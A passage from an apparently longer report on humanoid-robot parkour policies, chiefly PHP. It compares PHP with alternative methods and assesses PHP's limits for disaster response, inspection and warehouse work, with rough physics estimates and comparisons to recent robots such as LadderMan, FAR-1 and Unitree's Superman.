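For a wall close to the robot's own height, PHP has the strongest published result, though it succeeded in only half its attempts. The method needs accurate recordings and a lot of simulated practice.

Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors looks like the better starting point if the obstacles fall into a few known types and reliability matters more than height. It has good results on both single obstacles and courses, and its final policy needed about 2.9 billion practice steps, compared with 7.9 billion for PHP's student alone. Training requires labelled obstacle types, so the method may suit irregular terrain less well.

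Light-Loco-Parkour is designed for a robot that mostly walks but occasionally has to climb or vault. It would also suit a team that has only video of each skill, if someone can place the obstacles by hand. If the robot only has to handle stairs, gaps and low platforms, the system in *Now You See That* has been tested in more real trials and doesn't need vaulting skills.

Deep Whole-body Parkour makes sense when an operator wants a particular movement at a particular obstacle, such as a dive roll for a demonstration. Its developers have also released their training infrastructure. Wang and colleagues' method suits a laboratory that already has motion-capture cameras and wants to study how far a skill learned from one video generalizes.

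Before considering a replacement, a team with a working version of PHP could add a few frames of proprioceptive history, a reward for safe hand placement, and runs in which the robot turns away from a box, testing each change separately.

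## Judging its use for practical work

Wu and colleagues tested PHP on solid boxes, with a person choosing the route. They report that the policy cannot identify objects, that its camera has a short range and a narrow view, and that the robot's hands are weak. All of these limits would matter more on a work site than in these tests.

### Obstacles that break, tip or move

The policy can barely distinguish a 76 cm stack of empty cardboard boxes from a concrete block of the same height, and it treats a person lying on the floor as another low obstacle. The operator could steer around anything unsuitable in the trials, but in a damaged building might have to notice it on a video feed.

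An obstacle can also look sturdy but move when the robot climbs it. Suppose the robot climbs a crate 76 cm high and 50 cm deep, pulling the top edge towards itself with 100 newtons. The crate will tip unless it weighs at least 31 kg. Wu and colleagues do not list obstacles that tip, slide or collapse among their training variations. The run in which people moved the blocks tested how the robot adjusts its approach, but not how it responds when a block shifts under its hands.

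PHP was trained only on boxes, whereas rubble has sloping faces, holes and loose pieces. It might cope with some of these, since Light-Loco-Parkour's robot climbed an obstacle with sloping sides that it had not trained on. But Wu and colleagues report no such test of PHP.

### Seeing far enough to stop

The camera's short range leaves a fast robot little time to choose a manoeuvre or stop. This is based on a rough calculation that assumes useful depth up to 3 m away, images that are 0.1 seconds old and a robot that can brake at 3 m/s².

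| Speed | Distance covered before the image arrives | Braking distance | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.17 m | 2.7 s |
| 2 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.67 m | 1.1 s |
| 3 m/s | 0.30 m | 1.50 m | 0.4 s |

A careful operator would therefore keep the robot to 1 m/s on an unfamiliar site. But at that speed it can't perform the vaults or climb the 1.25 m wall, which are the skills that made it famous.

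The G1's laser scanner, which PHP does not use, could help. *Humanoid Mobility via Attention-based Contacts* (2026) uses it to estimate the robot's position and map nearby ground heights on the robot's own computer. Zhao and colleagues warn that such maps depend on accurate calibration and position estimates, can add delay, and capture thin structures poorly. A height map also would not let the policy distinguish cardboard from concrete.

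### Hands and loads

Stronger hands would let the robot hang from a bar and, like a person, grab the edge if it slips while climbing. Without them, PHP's robot has to rely on its balance and on wrists that sometimes give way. Many jobs also require a robot to turn a handle or pick something up once it arrives, and PHP's policy isn't trained to do either.

An inspection robot also has to carry instruments. If the G1's torso weighs 15 kg, a 3 kg pack centred 15 cm behind the torso's centre of mass would shift the combined centre of mass back by 2.5 cm, the most PHP's training allowed for in that direction. The legs and arms would also have to lift the extra weight. Wu and colleagues do not report any runs with a load.

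### Disaster response and inspection in the press

Electronics For You reported in March that such abilities could help humanoids in disaster zones, industrial facilities and urban infrastructure. The PHP paper is more modest and calls parkour a "testbed" for agile movement. The tests cover little of what the article describes:

| Ability in the article | Closest test of PHP |
|---|---|
| Climbing debris | Climbing solid boxes |
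| Using stairs | Crossing a single 36 cm obstacle |
| Moving through tight spaces | None |
| Stepping across gaps | None |

Stairs are probably harder for PHP than their step height suggests, because they leave no room to walk between steps the way the robot walks between obstacles on PHP's courses.

Other robots have come closer to these uses. The four-legged ANYmal crossed rubble, though only in a simulation that used scans of it. The AGIBOT A3 Ultra, a Chinese humanoid, climbs stairs and squeezes sideways through narrow gaps, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot navigates complex terrain on the fly* (2026).

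PHP's advantage is that the robot can climb onto things too high to step on. A loading dock, typically about 1.2 m high, is a plausible example of a sturdy, box-shaped obstacle at a workplace. But the robot climbed a wall of about that height in only half of its counted attempts, and most docks have stairs or a ramp nearby.

Even on the lower blocks, 27 successes in 30 would not be enough for routine work. At that rate, a robot crossing 20 such obstacles a day would fail about twice. Each time, a 35 kg machine could fall near people or equipment.

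### From walls to ladders

LadderMan (Zhao et al., June 2026), written by five of PHP's authors and four other researchers, covers a task closer to a real job. It uses the same expert-and-student training pattern as PHP, and the operator only tells the G1 to climb up or down.

LadderMan needs only one recording of a person on a ladder. For a ladder with a different slope or rung spacing, the software works out where each hand and foot should touch, and the expert earns reward for reaching those points. The reward also allows looser copying of the upper body, so the hands can reach for rungs in new positions. Zhao and colleagues tried three ladder shapes in simulation. Ordinary motion tracking succeeded only on the recorded ladder, while their method learned all three.

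The real robot's 22 successes in 30 attempts depended on much cleaner vision than PHP uses. A neural network replaced the camera's own depth measurements, and about a tenth of the training images showed only the ladder's rungs, so that the policy would not depend on the rails and supports around them. The robot succeeded in only 5 of 30 attempts without the network, and in none of 30 without the rung-only images. The pipes, cables and railings that fill a real site might cause problems for PHP's camera too.

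At the top, the robot straightened a painting, changed a light bulb and handed over a box. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled its arms while a separately trained policy kept its lower body balanced. When the team used an existing whole-body control policy instead, the robot often lost its balance.

Zhao and colleagues have not extended the method to vertical ladders, which are common on industrial structures. The robot can keep its weight roughly above its feet on a sloping ladder, but on a vertical one its body hangs out behind them. If a 35 kg robot's centre of mass is 20 cm out from the rungs and its hands are 60 cm above its feet, the hands have to pull with about 114 newtons just to stop it falling backwards. The robot also has no dexterous hands, which limits what it can do at the top.

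Maintenance work involves more than climbing. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark for humanoids, scores the whole job of changing a bulb, from positioning the ladder to disposing of the old bulb, and limits how hard the hands may squeeze. LadderMan, by contrast, begins with the ladder already in place. A test like *Fiatlux* for PHP might require the robot to cross a cluttered room, read a gauge and return without damaging anything.

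### Adding a model that recognises objects

Wu and colleagues suggest adding scene understanding and richer commands, such as language. Later work from C. Karen Liu, one of PHP's leaders, shows one way to do this. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) connected a G1 to GPT Astra, an OpenAI model that understands images and text. The model keeps track of where it has seen things and calls on ready-made skills for walking, picking up objects and opening drawers. If a skill fails, the model is notified and can choose again.

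In a kitchen the system had not seen before, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine that was initially out of sight. PHP could in principle become another skill in such a library. The larger model would determine whether an object is safe to climb, and PHP's policy would do the climbing. PHP would first need training runs in which the robot stops or turns away, so that the policy does not carry on when the larger model rejects a climb.

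Amazon FAR has since developed a large perception model, FAR-1. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026), it has 62 billion parameters, roughly 20,000 times as many as PHP's student. It processes text, images and depth maps, and can pick out objects, estimate distances and predict how a scene will change. It scored 58.1 on a test of outlining objects from open-ended descriptions, compared with 54.1 for Meta's specialised SAM 3.

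FAR-1 produces a short response to a new camera image in under 200 milliseconds. A robot running at 3 m/s could travel up to 60 cm in that time, which is too far for the model to guide hand placement in a vault. At 1 m/s the robot would travel up to 20 cm, so a model this fast could help choose a route while a small policy like PHP's controls the joints.

### What Amazon's robots do

Amazon says FAR-1 powers about 500 of its production robots. Its documented connection to PHP is that the same laboratory developed both. Amazon has not said that FAR-1 derives from PHP or announced any warehouse robot that uses PHP.

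The 500 robots that would run FAR-1 are also only about one in 2,000 of Amazon's fleet. Francis reported in *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot* (2025) that the company had deployed its millionth robot by July 2025. A separate model, DeepFleet, directs traffic among the warehouse robots, and Amazon expected it to make their travel 10% more efficient.

Many of these robots have wheels and carry heavy loads. The Robot Report lists Hercules, which lifts up to 567 kg, and Titan, which carries up to 1,134 kg. Amazon can keep its warehouse floors flat, and on a flat floor wheels are simpler than legs and use less energy. A humanoid would be more useful in places that Amazon cannot rebuild, such as a customer's front steps, but no PHP demonstration has shown a robot carrying a parcel.

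Even a robot designed for warehouses may not stay in use there. Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robotic arms, in October 2025. By 25 February 2026, it had stopped using Blue Jay in its operations but planned to keep using the underlying technology, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (2025).

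### Faster robots and unopened jars

Humanoids have become much more athletic since PHP appeared. In August 2026, Unitree introduced Superman, which jumps 2 m from a standing start and reaches 12.66 m/s, nearly four times the peak speed of PHP's cat vault. For practical work, a buyer would also need to know how much it can carry, on what surfaces and how many times in a row. TechNode's *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026) notes that Unitree has not published those details, and the announcement does not mean the robot is in commercial production.

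A few days later, more than 2,000 robots entered the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. One ran 100 m in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, and another ran 400 m in 38.15 seconds, almost five seconds faster than the human record. But robots struggled to open jars and pick up beans with tweezers, as Gil reported in *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match* (2026).

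A robot running on a track repeats much the same movement on a predictable surface. To open a jar, a robot has to find the lid, grip it without slipping and adjust its force as the lid starts to turn. PHP falls between the two, because the robot has to fit its movements to an obstacle it sees but does not have to change or use the object.

The rules of the games could also be used to score practical work. In events based on jobs, a robot generally earned full credit for working autonomously and half for working by remote control. Under them, LadderMan's bulb change would earn half credit for the work at the top. PHP is harder to score because the policy and the operator share the decisions.

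A site in the United States may first have trouble buying the robot, which is made by Unitree, a Chinese company. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission moved to ban imports of foreign-made humanoids, citing cybersecurity and supply-chain risks, according to Gil. Moving PHP to another robot would mean retargeting the clips, retraining the experts and the student, and checking whether the new robot's wrists can take the load.
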